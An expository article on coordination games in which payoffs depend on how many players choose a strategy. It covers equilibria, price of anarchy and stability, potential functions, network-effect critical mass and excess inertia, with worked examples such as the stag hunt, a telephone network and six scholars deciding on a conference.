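# How efficient equilibria are when payoffs depend on how many players choose the same strategy

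## Games that reward choosing what others choose

In a coordination game, each person does better by making the same choice as other people. Examples include choosing which side of the road to drive on, which messaging service to install, which technical standard to build a product around, and where to meet. Such games usually have more than one stable outcome. Some are worse than others, sometimes for everybody, but they can persist because nobody can improve matters by changing course alone. Economists and computer scientists have therefore asked how much a group loses when it settles into one of these outcomes instead of the best one it could reach together.

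### The basic terms

A game has players, such as people, firms or countries, and each player has a set of strategies to choose from. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* completed the definition with a rule that assigns each player a payoff for every combination of strategies. The payoff can represent money, time saved or anything else the player wants more of.

In these games, a player's payoff depends only on which strategy they choose and how many players, including themselves, choose it. It doesn't matter who the other players are. This is a count-dependent payoff, written f(k) when k players choose the strategy. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, used the same restriction for choices between two options, but he counted only the other players, so his numbers are one lower than k. Part of a payoff may not depend on the count. This part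 is the strategy's standalone value, such as what a computer is worth to its owner even if nobody else buys that model.

*Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) defines an equilibrium as an outcome in which each player's strategy is optimal against the strategies of the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Players can also randomise, for instance by tossing a coin. An equilibrium in which no player randomises is a pure Nash equilibrium, and from here on "equilibrium" alone means that kind.

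Welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs, and the optimum is the outcome with the largest sum. Adding payoffs across people is not always meaningful. Schelling remarked that one cannot sum reactions to smells and noises over a population, but that hours lost in a queue add up to a total of some interest. He used totals partly because he had assumed that all his players had the same payoffs.

### Three small games

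Two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both swerve to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass and each gets f(2) = 1. If they choose differently, they collide and each gets f(1) = 0. Both-left and both-right are equilibria, each with welfare 2, and neither driver has any reason to prefer one to the other. This is a game of pure matching, in which the only difficulty is predicting which side the other driver will choose.

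The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag or a hare. It takes both of them to catch the stag, but either can catch a hare alone. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the hunter who chooses the row.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, the hare has a standalone value of 3, which a hunter gets whatever the other does. The stag has no standalone value and yields something only if both hunters choose it, so f(1) = 0 and f(2) = 4. Again there are two equilibria, both-stag and both-hare, but here both hunters prefer both-stag, which is also the riskier one. A hunter who thinks the other will choose the stag with probability p expects 4p from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare, so the stag has the higher expected payoff only if p is above 3/4.

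The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a version with two generals. If both keep the peace, each gets 4. If both go to war, each gets 2. If only one goes to war, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. Peace and war are both equilibria. Schelling thought peace was the more plausible outcome if the players are rational and sure of each other's payoffs, though not every game theorist agrees. But he also thought a little nervousness about the other side's intentions could spread until peace broke down.

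The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma needs a contract or some form of coercion, while the good outcome in the stag hunt is self-sustaining once the players expect it. Schelling likewise distinguished improvements that are self-enforcing once people reach them from those that are not.

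The third game is a service worth more with more users. Suppose that ten households can each connect to a telephone network at a cost of 10. A connected household gets 1 from the line itself, because it can call the fire brigade, and 2 for every other connected household. With k households connected, each of them gets

f(k) = 1 + 2(k − 1) − 10 = 2k − 11,

and a household that stays out gets 0. If nobody has a telephone, the first household to connect would get f(1) = −9, so nobody does, and that is an equilibrium. If all ten are connected each gets f(10) = 9, and none wants to give up the line. No number in between is stable: with one to five connected, those inside are losing and would leave, and with six to nine, those outside would gain by joining. Welfare is 0 at the empty equilibrium and 90 at the full one. Everybody prefers the second, as in the stag hunt, but getting there takes more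 than one trusting partner.

In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) split the value of such a good in the same way. A consumer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is the basic willingness to pay, which varies from person to person, and v(y) is the extra value the consumer expects from a network of y users. Their first example is the telephone. The effect can also be indirect. Computer buyers care how many others own similar machines because more owners lead to more software. The size of the network depends on which products are compatible. Any brand of stereo phonograph plays the same records, so all stereo owners count as one network, while users of two incompatible message systems are counted separately.

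When systems are incompatible, players may also disagree about which one to share. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose between two messaging services, Alpha and Beta, that cannot exchange messages. Being on the same service is worth 2 to each of them. Ann also gets a standalone value of 1 from Alpha and 0 from Beta, while Ben gets 1 from Beta and 0 from Alpha.

| | Ben: Alpha | Ben: Beta |
|---|---|---|
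| **Ann: Alpha** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: Beta** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both-Alpha and both-Beta are equilibria with the same welfare, 5, so an outsider who cares only about the total is indifferent between them. Ann and Ben each prefer the equilibrium at their own favourite, but both would rather share the other's favourite than be alone.

In all of these games, players do better when others make the same choice, at least if that choice needs others to succeed. Congestion has the opposite effect. Each driver who joins a busy road slows down the others, so players have reason to spread out.

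### Two ratios

The price of anarchy is optimal welfare divided by welfare at the worst equilibrium. The price of stability is optimal welfare divided by welfare at the best equilibrium. A value of 1 means no loss. (When players bear costs instead of earning payoffs, one turns the fraction over, so that a larger number still means a larger loss.)

In the stag hunt, welfare is 8 if both hunters go for the stag, 6 if both go for hares and 3 if they split. The optimum is 8 and the worst equilibrium gives 6, so the price of anarchy is 8/6, or 4/3. The best equilibrium is the optimum, so the price of stability is 1. Hunters who settle on hares lose a quarter of the optimal welfare, and steering them to the better equilibrium could recover the whole loss.

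The price of anarchy measures how bad the worst equilibrium is, not how likely it is, and one can rise as the other falls. If the value of a hare drops from 3 to 1, the price of anarchy rises to 8/2 = 4, but hunting stag becomes much easier to justify, since a hunter now needs only a one-in-four chance that the other will join in. Predicting which equilibrium players will reach requires other tools, such as risk dominance, which selects the equilibrium favoured when each of two players is very unsure what the other will do.

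Both ratios also leave out outcomes that are not equilibria. In the road game each ratio equals 1, even though the two drivers can collide. In the telephone game the worst equilibrium has welfare 0, so the price of anarchy has no finite value, and the difference of 90 is more informative.

The price of stability can also exceed 1. Suppose Ann's and Ben's standalone value for their favourite service is 3 instead of 1. Together on Alpha, Ann gets 5 and Ben gets 2, for a total of 7. Together on Beta, these payoffs are reversed. Neither outcome is an equilibrium, because Ben would leave Alpha to get 3 alone on Beta, and Ann would leave Beta to get 3 alone on Alpha. In the only equilibrium, each is alone on their favourite service and welfare is 6, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 7/6. When Ben leaves Alpha, he gains 1 and Ann loses 2, but her loss doesn't affect his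 payoff. Better communication would not help, because one player would still gain by leaving whichever service they shared.

### Where the question came from

Early work examined how people find an equilibrium at all. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling moved from games like chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, to situations that mix common and conflicting interests. He also tried pure matching problems on students and colleagues. When two people had to name the same positive integer to win a prize, most tended to name 1, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. When the task was to meet a stranger in New York without arranging it beforehand, many of his students chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon, according to the American Economic Association. Schelling told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that he had designed the exercise to learn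 whether people could coordinate without communicating. He called such natural answers focal points.

In his 1973 paper on hockey helmets, Schelling plots the payoff from each of two choices against the number of people making it, and adds a line for the collective total. He uses these graphs to show how a population can be stuck at the worse of two equilibria, with everyone waiting for the others to switch. He also covers less regular cases. In his account of daylight saving time, things go best if everybody adopts it and tolerably if nobody does. An even split is worst, even for a person who is in step with half the population.

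The other line began with Robert Rosenthal, who studied games in which players choose among shared resources and the cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it. He proved that every such game has a pure equilibrium, using what later authors named a potential function, a single function of all players' choices that changes by exactly a player's gain when that player alone switches. Rosenthal's games are now called "congestion games", which is a little misleading. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues point out in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* that the class also includes games in which players split the cost of a network link equally, so each additional user makes the link cheaper for the rest.

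Katz and Shapiro studied markets in which firms set output and consumers must guess the size of a network before they buy. They found that there can be several outcomes in which the guesses are correct. If consumers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. How efficient an outcome is depends on who counts as a player, and their measure of welfare includes both the firms' profits and the consumers' gains.

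The worst-case ratio came from computer science. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, wanted to know how much performance the internet loses because its users act selfishly. They observed that earlier studies had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, and proposed using the worst one instead. They studied congestion and allowed users to randomise. For example, suppose two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. If each picks a link by tossing a coin, neither can do better by changing, and half the time both land on the same link. The expected load on the busier link is then 1.5, against 1 if they had taken separate links, which gives a ratio of 3/2. Without randomising, the users take separate links in every equilibrium and there is no loss, so the ratio depends on which kind of equilibrium is allowed. They called their measure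 the "coordination ratio", but used the term "price of anarchy" in the abstract of the journal version, *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009).

Anshelevich and colleagues named the price of stability and gave it a practical interpretation. In many networks, a protocol proposes a solution to all users, and each user can accept it or defect. The best a protocol designer can do is propose the best equilibrium, and the price of stability measures how much worse that equilibrium is than the optimum.

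### The order of the analysis

Suppose six scholars are each deciding whether to attend a conference, and each enjoys it more when more of the others come. An analyst lists the payoffs from attending and from staying home at every attendance level, then finds the equilibria, which are the levels at which nobody wants to switch. Next, the analyst finds the level with the largest total payoff and compares that total with the total at each equilibrium. One can do this by hand for six people, but for larger games theorists prove bounds on the price of stability and the price of anarchy that hold for whole families of payoffs. They also ask how the bounds change if a few scholars can revise their plans together, or if each cares only about the attendance of a few friends.

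A bound does not determine which equilibrium the six players will reach. Predicting that requires a theory, and experiments with real people to test it. A telephone company or a standards body must also estimate the payoffs from what users do and pay before it can compare the loss with the cost of a remedy.

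## Writing down the payoffs and finding the equilibria

The payoffs in the games so far were given. An analyst modeling a real case has to decide what the payoffs depend on, and some of those decisions affect whether the game has an equilibrium and how many it has.

### What the payoffs depend on

Sharing a strategy with other players may be worth more on some strategies than on others. For example, an extra contact may be worth more on a service that carries video than on one that carries only text. The analyst then needs a separate function f_s(k) for each strategy s, where k is the number of players who choose it.

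Players may also differ in standalone value. Katz and Shapiro let consumers differ only in this respect and assume that everyone puts the same value on a network of a given size. This is convenient, but people who badly want a telephone probably also make more calls, so they would value the same network more.

Counting users treats them as interchangeable, which may be wrong. *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* (Rohlfs, 1974) begins with the general case, in which it matters who else subscribes. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011), an introduction to that work, gives an example with four people. Persons 1 and 2 want to talk only to each other, and so do persons 3 and 4. If the price is low enough, there are four equilibria: nobody subscribes, either pair does, or all four do. A model that uses only the number of subscribers cannot distinguish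 persons 1 and 2 subscribing, which is stable, from persons 1 and 3 subscribing, which is not.

Konishi, Le Breton and Weber (2026), in *Coalitional Stability in a Class of Social Interactions Games*, deal with such cases by giving each pair of players its own term in the payoff. Such games can have many equilibria. The paper cites one with 46 players and two actions in which Dower and co-authors found 86 equilibria.

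People who stay out may also gain or lose as others join. In the telephone game, a household without a line gets 0 however many others connect. Suppose instead that it loses 0.5 for every connected household, perhaps because shops stop taking orders by post. If m of the ten households are outside, each of them gets −0.5(10 − m) = 0.5m − 5, so staying out is another strategy whose payoff depends only on how many choose it. An outsider now gains by connecting once four others have connected, rather than five. With three or more strategies, a payoff that depends on how many people chose differently generally can't be rewritten this way, and the analyst needs something like the model of Konishi and colleagues, which allows such payoffs.

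From here on, a player i who chooses strategy s gets

v_i(s) + f_s(n_s),

where v_i(s) is the standalone value of s to that player, net of any price, and n_s is the number of players who choose s.

### Identical players

Suppose first that strategies have no standalone values and all share one strictly increasing function f. Then the only equilibria are the outcomes in which every player chooses the same strategy.

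To prove this, take any outcome in which players use at least two strategies, and call two of them a and b, with n_a ≥ n_b. A player on b gets f(n_b). If she moves to a, she gets f(n_a + 1), because her move adds one to the count there. Since n_a + 1 is larger than n_b, she gains, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. If instead all n players share one strategy, anyone who leaves gets f(1) instead of f(n) and loses. A game with m strategies therefore has exactly m equilibria. Even a balanced split is unstable. If six people divide three and three and f(k) = k, anyone who switches gets 4 instead of 3.

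Divided outcomes remain impossible when the strategies have different functions. If both a and b were in use at an equilibrium, nobody on a would want to move to b, so f_a(n_a) ≥ f_b(n_b + 1), and nobody on b would want to move to a, so f_b(n_b) ≥ f_a(n_a + 1). If f_a is strictly increasing and f_b never falls, this gives

f_a(n_a) ≥ f_b(n_b + 1) ≥ f_b(n_b) ≥ f_a(n_a + 1) > f_a(n_a),

which is a contradiction. This is why the ten households had no equilibrium between zero and ten, since staying out always paid 0. Some unanimous outcomes may now fail too, because players will abandon a if f_b(1) is greater than f_a(n). But a lasting split requires players who differ, as Ann and Ben did when each had a strong preference for a different service.

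Identical players also have an equilibrium in which everyone picks each of the m strategies with probability 1/m. The number of other players on a strategy then has the same distribution for every strategy, so all strategies offer the same expected payoff and nobody gains by changing. This equilibrium is inefficient. Two drivers who pick sides by tossing a coin collide half the time, and six people with two strategies and f(k) = k expect 1 + 5/2 = 3.5 each, compared with 6 if they all choose the same strategy. The equilibrium is also fragile, because if one driver is even slightly more likely to choose left, the other strictly prefers left.

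### The potential function

When players differ, checking every outcome by hand soon becomes impractical. Rosenthal's potential function shows that an equilibrium exists without such a search. For the payoffs used here it is

Φ = the sum of v_i(s_i) over all players + the sum of f_s(1) + f_s(2) + … + f_s(n_s) over all strategies,

where s_i is the strategy that player i has chosen.

Φ is the total of what the players get on arrival if they arrive one at a time. The first to choose s gets f_s(1) plus their own standalone value, the second gets f_s(2) plus their own standalone value, and so on. The total is the same whatever order the players arrive in, so any player can be treated as the last arrival. Suppose player i switches from a to b. Removing i from a lowers Φ by v_i(a) + f_a(n_a), which is i's payoff before the move. Adding i to b raises Φ by v_i(b) + f_b(n_b + 1), which is i's payoff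 after the move. The change in Φ therefore equals i's gain.

There are finitely many outcomes, so at least one maximizes Φ. Any such outcome is an equilibrium, because a move that benefited a player would raise Φ above its maximum. Players can reach an equilibrium by moving one at a time, and only when they gain. Each move raises Φ, so no outcome can recur, and the moves must eventually stop at an outcome where nobody can gain by moving. Milchtaich (2009), in *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences*, credits later authors with extending Rosenthal's argument to players with their own standalone values, and notes that the extension does not depend on crowding being harmful.

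The players have to move one at a time. If two drivers on different sides of the road switch at the same time, they are still on different sides, and they can repeat this forever.

*A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* reports a proof by Ieong and colleagues that, when payoffs depend only on the strategy and the number of players choosing it, the number of improving moves grows at most polynomially with the size of the game. One can see why by replacing each payoff with its rank. This does not change which moves players want to make. With n players and m strategies there are at most mn different payoffs, so no rank exceeds mn. Φ computed from ranks is then a sum of n whole numbers and cannot exceed mn². Each improving move raises it by at least 1, so six players with two strategies must stop within 72 moves. The argument fails when players have personal standalone values,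 because one ranking no longer fits all players, but the moves still end.

An outcome with a high potential need not have high welfare. In the stag hunt, Φ is 3 + 3 = 6 when both hunters choose the hare, 0 + 4 = 4 when both choose the stag, and 3 when they split. The potential is highest when both choose the hare, even though welfare is higher when both choose the stag. This is because the first hunter to choose the stag adds only f(1) = 0 to Φ, and Φ leaves out the 4 he receives once his partner joins him.

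### Six scholars and a conference

*When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a conference with six possible attendees as the benchmark for an experiment with AI agents. Scholar 1 gets a standalone value of 1 from attending, scholar 2 gets 2, and so on up to scholar 6. Attending costs 4.4, and each attendee gets 0.5 for every other attendee. If k scholars attend, an attending scholar i gets i − 4.4 + 0.5(k − 1). A scholar who stays home gets 0.

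Scholars 5 and 6 attend whatever the others do, because they get 0.6 and 1.6 even alone. Scholar 4 would lose 0.4 alone but gets 0.6 with those two there, and so attends. With these three attending, scholar 3 gets 0.1 and attends too. Scholar 1 never attends, because the payoff is −0.9 even with all five others present. Scholar 2 can therefore be joined by at most four others, for a payoff of at most −0.4, and also stays at home. In the only equilibrium, scholars 3 to 6 attend, although the total payoff would be higher if all six did.

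The potential leads to the same place. Starting from an empty conference and adding scholars in order of enthusiasm gives:

| Attending | Latest arrival | Arrival's payoff | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0 |
| 1 | Scholar 6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Scholar 5 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Scholar 4 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | Scholar 3 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | Scholar 2 | −0.4 | 3.0 |
| 6 | Scholar 1 | −0.9 | 2.1 |

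Φ is highest when four scholars sign up. If all six had signed up, scholar 1 would gain 0.9 by withdrawing and scholar 2 would then gain 0.4 by withdrawing too, so the group would reach the same equilibrium.

The game has only one equilibrium because the scholars' standalone values differ a lot relative to how much they value company. Each arrival in the table has a standalone value 1 lower than the one before and finds one more person there, worth only 0.5, so the payoffs fall by 0.5 a row. If each other attendee were instead worth 1.5 and attending cost 7.2, the payoffs would rise from −1.2 for scholar 6 to 1.3 for scholar 1, and there would be two equilibria, one with nobody attending and one with everybody attending.

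The calculation also assumes that the scholars know each other's values and trust each other to reason correctly. Scholar 3 gains only 0.1 from attending if the three others attend, and loses 0.4 if one of them stays away, so she should stay at home if she thinks the chance of that is above one in five.

### Large populations and critical mass

In a market with thousands of buyers, no one can consider every other buyer individually. But one buyer hardly affects the total, so each can treat the size of the network as given and needs only to guess it. Katz and Shapiro assumed that all buyers make the same guess and required it to be correct, but did not model how buyers form it. The result is a fulfilled-expectations equilibrium, in which the number who join equals the number everyone expected to join.

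Rohlfs studied a telephone-style service of this kind. In Schmalensee's version, using the service is worth vz, where z is the share of the population that subscribes and v is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across people, so the service has no standalone value. If everyone expects a share z to subscribe at price p, a person joins if vz is at least p, or equivalently if v is at least p/z. The share who join is therefore 1 − p/z, or zero if z is below p.

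Expectations are correct when z = 1 − p/z, which rearranges to z² − z + p = 0 and has the solutions

z = (1 ± √(1 − 4p)) / 2.

At a price of 0.16 the square root is 0.6, so the solutions are 0.2 and 0.8. A share of zero is also an equilibrium, since the service is worthless to anyone who expects no one else to use it.

The equilibria at 0 and 0.8 are stable, meaning that the share returns to them after a small error in expectations, but the one at 0.2 is not. If people expect a share of 0.25 to join, 0.36 do. If they take that as their next guess, 0.56 join, then 0.71, then 0.78, and the share climbs towards 0.8. If they start by expecting 0.19, only 0.158 join, which is below the price, so nobody joins in the next round. The share of 0.2 is the critical mass at this price. People must start by expecting more than this for the network to settle at 0.8 rather than collapse to 0.

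The unstable equilibrium exists only because each person has a negligible effect on the share of people who subscribe. Suppose there are 100 people with values 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the 20 with the highest values subscribe. The next person has a value of 0.80 and would raise the share to 0.21, so the service would be worth 0.168 to her, more than the price. She joins, and others follow. The only pure equilibria are 0 and 81 subscribers. In a finite population, the critical mass is a threshold but not an equilibrium, as it was for the ten households.

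A lower price reduces the critical mass. At a price of 0.09, the critical mass is 0.1 and the large equilibrium rises to 0.9. At 0.25, the two positive solutions meet at one half, and above that price the only equilibrium is zero. Yet, as Schmalensee points out, three quarters of the population would pay more than 0.25 if everybody subscribed. Above that price, the others would leave, making the service less attractive to those who remained, until nobody was left. *The Economics of Networks* uses "critical mass" differently, to mean the smallest network that can be in equilibrium as costs fall, which here would be one half.

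The payoff vz multiplies two terms where the general formula adds them. Milchtaich shows that taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A person joins if log v + log z ≥ log p, which is equivalent to vz ≥ p, so the equilibria do not change. But the logarithms are not amounts of money, so we still have to calculate welfare from the original payoffs.

A standalone value can remove the equilibrium at zero. University of Toronto's *CSC200*, a set of lecture slides based on a textbook by Easley and Kleinberg, replaces z in the payoff with 1 + az², so that the service is worth v even to someone alone on it. With a = 4 and a price of 0.95, a network with no users first gains the 5% of people who value the service most, then a few more, and stops growing at about 7%. Another stable equilibrium exists at 64%, but the network cannot reach it unaided. If the price falls to 0.90, the equilibrium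 at 7% disappears and growth from zero continues to 69%.

The definition of fulfilled expectations does not determine which equilibrium occurs. *The Economics of Networks* calls it natural to assume the largest one. Rohlfs held that the outcome depends on where the market starts and how it adjusts. That view seems safer for a new service with no users.

### One-sided benefits

The potential function works because the total is the same whatever order the players arrive in. This can fail if one player enjoys another's company and the other does not care, because the total then includes the benefit only if the player who cares arrives after the other.

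*Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination* (Anshelevich and Sekar, 2018) gives a game with three players and three strategies that has no pure equilibrium. The first three columns of numbers are standalone values, and √2 is about 1.41.

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 | Gets 1 more if on the same strategy as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | √2 | 1 | 0 | Player 2 |
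| **Player 2** | 0 | √2 | 1 | Player 3 |
| **Player 3** | 1 | 0 | √2 | Player 1 |

Player 1 can get a payoff of √2 by choosing strategy 1 alone, or a payoff of 2 by joining player 2 on strategy 2. So player 1 chooses strategy 2 if player 2 does, and otherwise chooses strategy 1. Similarly, player 2 chooses strategy 3 if player 3 does, and otherwise strategy 2, and player 3 chooses strategy 1 if player 1 does, and otherwise strategy 3.

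This game has no pure equilibrium. Player 1 never wants strategy 3, so she would have to be on strategy 1 or strategy 2. If she is on strategy 1, player 3 joins her there, so player 2 stays on strategy 2, and player 1 then wants to move to strategy 2. If she is on strategy 2, player 3 stays on strategy 3 and player 2 joins him there, which leaves player 1 alone, so she wants to move back to strategy 1.

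Anshelevich and Sekar's proof is shorter but omits a case. It relies on some player getting less than √2 unless all three choose different strategies. This is false when players 1 and 2 choose strategy 2 and player 3 chooses strategy 3, since everyone then gets at least √2. Player 2 still gains by moving to strategy 3, so their conclusion holds.

If players can randomise, the game does have an equilibrium. In it, each player chooses her favourite strategy with probability √2 − 1, about 0.41, and otherwise the one that is worth 1 to her alone. Both strategies then give her an expected payoff of √2, which is no more than she could get by ignoring the other players.

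A potential function can still exist when players benefit unequally. Suppose some scholars care twice as much as others about attendance at the conference, but each values all fellow attendees equally. Dividing each scholar's payoff by how much that scholar cares about attendance leaves every choice unchanged and restores a common f, so a potential function exists again. Anshelevich and Sekar prove more generally that a potential function exists if every pair of players divides its joint benefit in proportion to fixed personal weights. No such weights fit their three-player game, because player 1 cares only about player 2, player 2 only about player 3, and player 3 only about player 1.

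With only two strategies, an equilibrium exists no matter how one-sided the benefits are, as long as no player is worse off when others join their strategy. Anshelevich and Sekar find it in two rounds. First, players on strategy 1 move to strategy 2, one at a time, until none of them wants to. Then players on strategy 2 move to strategy 1 until none of them wants to. The second round only adds players to strategy 1 and removes them from strategy 2, so nobody on strategy 1 has a new reason to leave.

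## Finding the best outcome and measuring the shortfall

Joining a network makes it more useful to the people already on it, and leaving makes it less useful to those who remain. A player deciding whether to switch has no reason to consider either effect, so an equilibrium can fall short of the optimum even when everyone has chosen sensibly and correctly predicted what the others would do.

### What a switch does to other people

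Suppose player i moves from strategy a to strategy b. Before the move, n_a players use a, including i, and n_b players use b. Player i's own gain is the change in the potential function. The n_b players on b also gain from the new arrival, and the n_a − 1 players left on a lose. The sum of these changes to the other players is the external effect of the switch:

E = n_b [f_b(n_b + 1) − f_b(n_b)] − (n_a − 1) [f_a(n_a) − f_a(n_a − 1)].

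When player i switches strategies, welfare changes by i's own gain plus E. A player may therefore turn down a switch that would raise welfare if E is positive, or make one that lowers it if E is negative.

When *a* means staying out, and the payoff from staying out doesn't depend on how many players do so, the second term is zero and E cannot be negative. For this reason, *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of markets with network effects, concludes that a network without rivals tends to have too few users. When two networks compete, joining one usually means giving up the other, so E can have either sign.

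The sign of E depends partly on the shape of f. Suppose six people use service a, two use b, and one of the six considers switching to b. If f(k) = k on both services, the five she leaves lose 1 each and the two she joins gain 1 each, so E = −3. Her own payoff from company also falls by 3, because she moves from a service with six users to one with three, counting herself. If she likes b better by 4, she switches and gains 1, but total welfare falls by 2.

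Suppose the benefit of company levels off, with f(k) = 12 − 12/k. The five she leaves lose only 0.4 each and the two she joins gain 2 each, so E = +2. Her own benefit from company falls by 2. If she likes b better by 1, she stays, although moving would raise welfare by 1. Farrell and Klemperer give a general test for large populations and networks that differ only in size. People are too ready to leave the larger network if x times the slope of f at x rises with x. A straight line meets this condition, though Farrell and Klemperer call that case unrealistic.

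When payoffs are straight lines of equal slope, E equals the mover's own gain or loss from the change in company, as in the first calculation. Welfare therefore counts each change in company twice, once for the mover and once for everyone else, while the potential function counts it once. Players whose moves raise the potential are therefore maximizing a sum that gives company half the weight it has in welfare.

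### The optimum in the two examples

For the six scholars, one can add the external effect to the earlier table of arrivals. Each newcomer brings 0.5 to everyone already attending.

| Attending | Latest arrival | Arrival's own payoff | Gain to those already there | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scholar 6 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Scholar 5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 3 | Scholar 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
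| 4 | Scholar 3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| 5 | Scholar 2 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 6 | Scholar 1 | −0.9 | 2.5 | 9.6 |

Each scholar who attends adds 1.6 to total welfare, including the two who would rather stay at home. Welfare is therefore highest when all six attend, at 9.6. In the only equilibrium, four attend and welfare is 6.4, so the optimum is 1.5 times as large.

The telephone-style service is worth vz to a subscriber, with v spread evenly from 0 to 1. Take the price p as the true cost of supplying one person. If the share z with the highest values subscribes, their average v is 1 − z/2, and welfare per head of the population is

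W(z) = z²(1 − z/2) − pz.

At a price of 0.16, the equilibrium at z = 0.8 gives a total net payoff of 0.384 − 0.128 = 0.256. Connecting everybody gives 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34, which is the maximum. The last fifth of the population would lose a total of 0.012 by joining, but the people already connected would gain 0.096. Even a person with v = 0 should have a line, because it costs 0.16 and is worth 0.5 to the others. This conclusion depends on the payoff vz, under which a contact who has no use for the telephone is worth as much as any other. That is hard to believe of a real telephone network.

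When the cost p is above 0.25, the only equilibrium is an empty network. Yet connecting everybody would create welfare of W(1) = 0.5 − p, which is positive until the cost reaches 0.5. At a cost of 0.3, for instance, the full network would create welfare of 0.2. If the cost falls over the years, the full network is worth having once the cost drops below 0.5, but there is no equilibrium with any subscribers until the cost falls to 0.25.

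Dong and Wu (2026), in *Building a Sovereign Benchmark The Limits of Private Coordination*, find the same gap in a model of financial institutions that decide whether to maintain the systems needed to use a government bond as common collateral. When a share A of them use the bond, each user gets bA, where b measures the bond's quality. One more user gains bA less her own costs, and existing users together gain another bA. A network can sustain itself only if the bond's quality reaches a minimum level, but it starts to create a surplus at a quality between half that minimum and the minimum itself. If the bond's quality is between the level where the surplus starts and the minimum, the network would be worth having but cannot survive without support.

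### Excess inertia and excess momentum

When a new technology competes with an old one, the external effect can make people switch too late or too early. They may stay with the old technology even though switching would raise total welfare (excess inertia), or switch even though doing so would lower it (excess momentum).

Suppose 20 people already use an old system and will not change, and 80 newcomers are about to choose between it and a new one. Each user gets 0.1 for every user of the same system, themselves included, and the new system also gives each of its users a standalone value of q. If the newcomers act together, each compares 10 on the old system with 8 + q on the new one, so they choose the new one if q is above 2. Their choice leaves each of the 20 earlier users with 2 instead of 10, a total loss of 160. It therefore raises welfare only if the newcomers' total gain, 80(q − 2),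 is more than 160, so q must be above 4. But a newcomer who expects the other 79 to choose the old system compares 10 with q + 0.1, and will choose the new one only if q is above 9.9.

If q is 3, newcomers switch if they act together, and welfare falls by 80. If q is 6, switching would raise welfare by 160, but newcomers all choose the old system if each expects the others to do so. The same market can therefore produce either error, depending on what the newcomers expect of one another.

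Farrell and Klemperer use a two-group model of this kind to reject the common belief that networks always change too slowly. If the earlier group is committed and the later group coordinates perfectly, inertia is never excessive, because the later group ignores the harm to the people it strands. Excess inertia requires a coordination failure in the later group. Its members may all wait because they expect the others to wait. Or the first to move may bear more than their share of the cost, like the first penguin to dive into water that may hold a predator.

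The penguin problem arises when a switch takes time. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that the first adopters of a new standard then bear a disproportionate share of the temporary cost of incompatibility, which can cause excess inertia. In the same model, the users left behind on the old standard are a source of excess momentum. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, had found that an industry could not become trapped in an inferior standard if the firms had identical preferences and complete information, but that it could if information was incomplete. The finding that firms avoid the trap under complete information is fragile because, when firms choose in turn, each has to trust that the next will follow, and Farrell and Klemperer note that people do not reliably reason through long chains of this sort.

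A seller can also cause excess momentum. In *The neo-Luddite's lament* (2000), Ellison and Fudenberg study software upgrades that can read old files but produce files that the old version cannot read. Suppose half of all users own the old version and the other half are new customers. Exchanging files with everybody is worth 8 to a user, the new version is better by 2, and the effort of learning it reduces an owner's payoff by 5. Without the upgrade, everybody uses the old version and gets 8 from the network. Once the new customers buy the upgrade, an owner who keeps the old version can read files only from other owners, which is worth 4. Upgrading gives her 2 + 8 − 5 = 5 before any payment to the seller, so she upgrades if the price is low enough. She ends up at least 3 worse off than without the upgrade, while the new version is worth only 2 more to each new customer. The seller may also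 lose, because buyers who foresee the upgrade will pay less for the first version.

### Ratio, difference or ranking

The ratio of 1.5 for the conference depends on which payoff counts as zero. Suppose a sponsor gives each of the six scholars 10, whether or not they attend. Nobody's choice changes, and the group still loses 3.2 by stopping at four attendees, but the ratio becomes 69.6/66.4, or about 1.05. If instead each scholar has already paid a non-refundable fee of 1, the ratio is 3.6/0.4 = 9. With a fee of 1.1, welfare at the equilibrium is −0.2, which makes the ratio negative and meaningless.

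A ratio is useful if payoffs have a natural zero and cannot be negative, as with hours of travel or the cost of building a network. It does not depend on the unit of measurement, so one can compare games of different sizes and prove bounds for a whole family of them. The absolute loss is better for deciding whether a remedy is worth its cost. A remedy that costs 2 and recovers 3.2 is worth buying whatever the ratio is.

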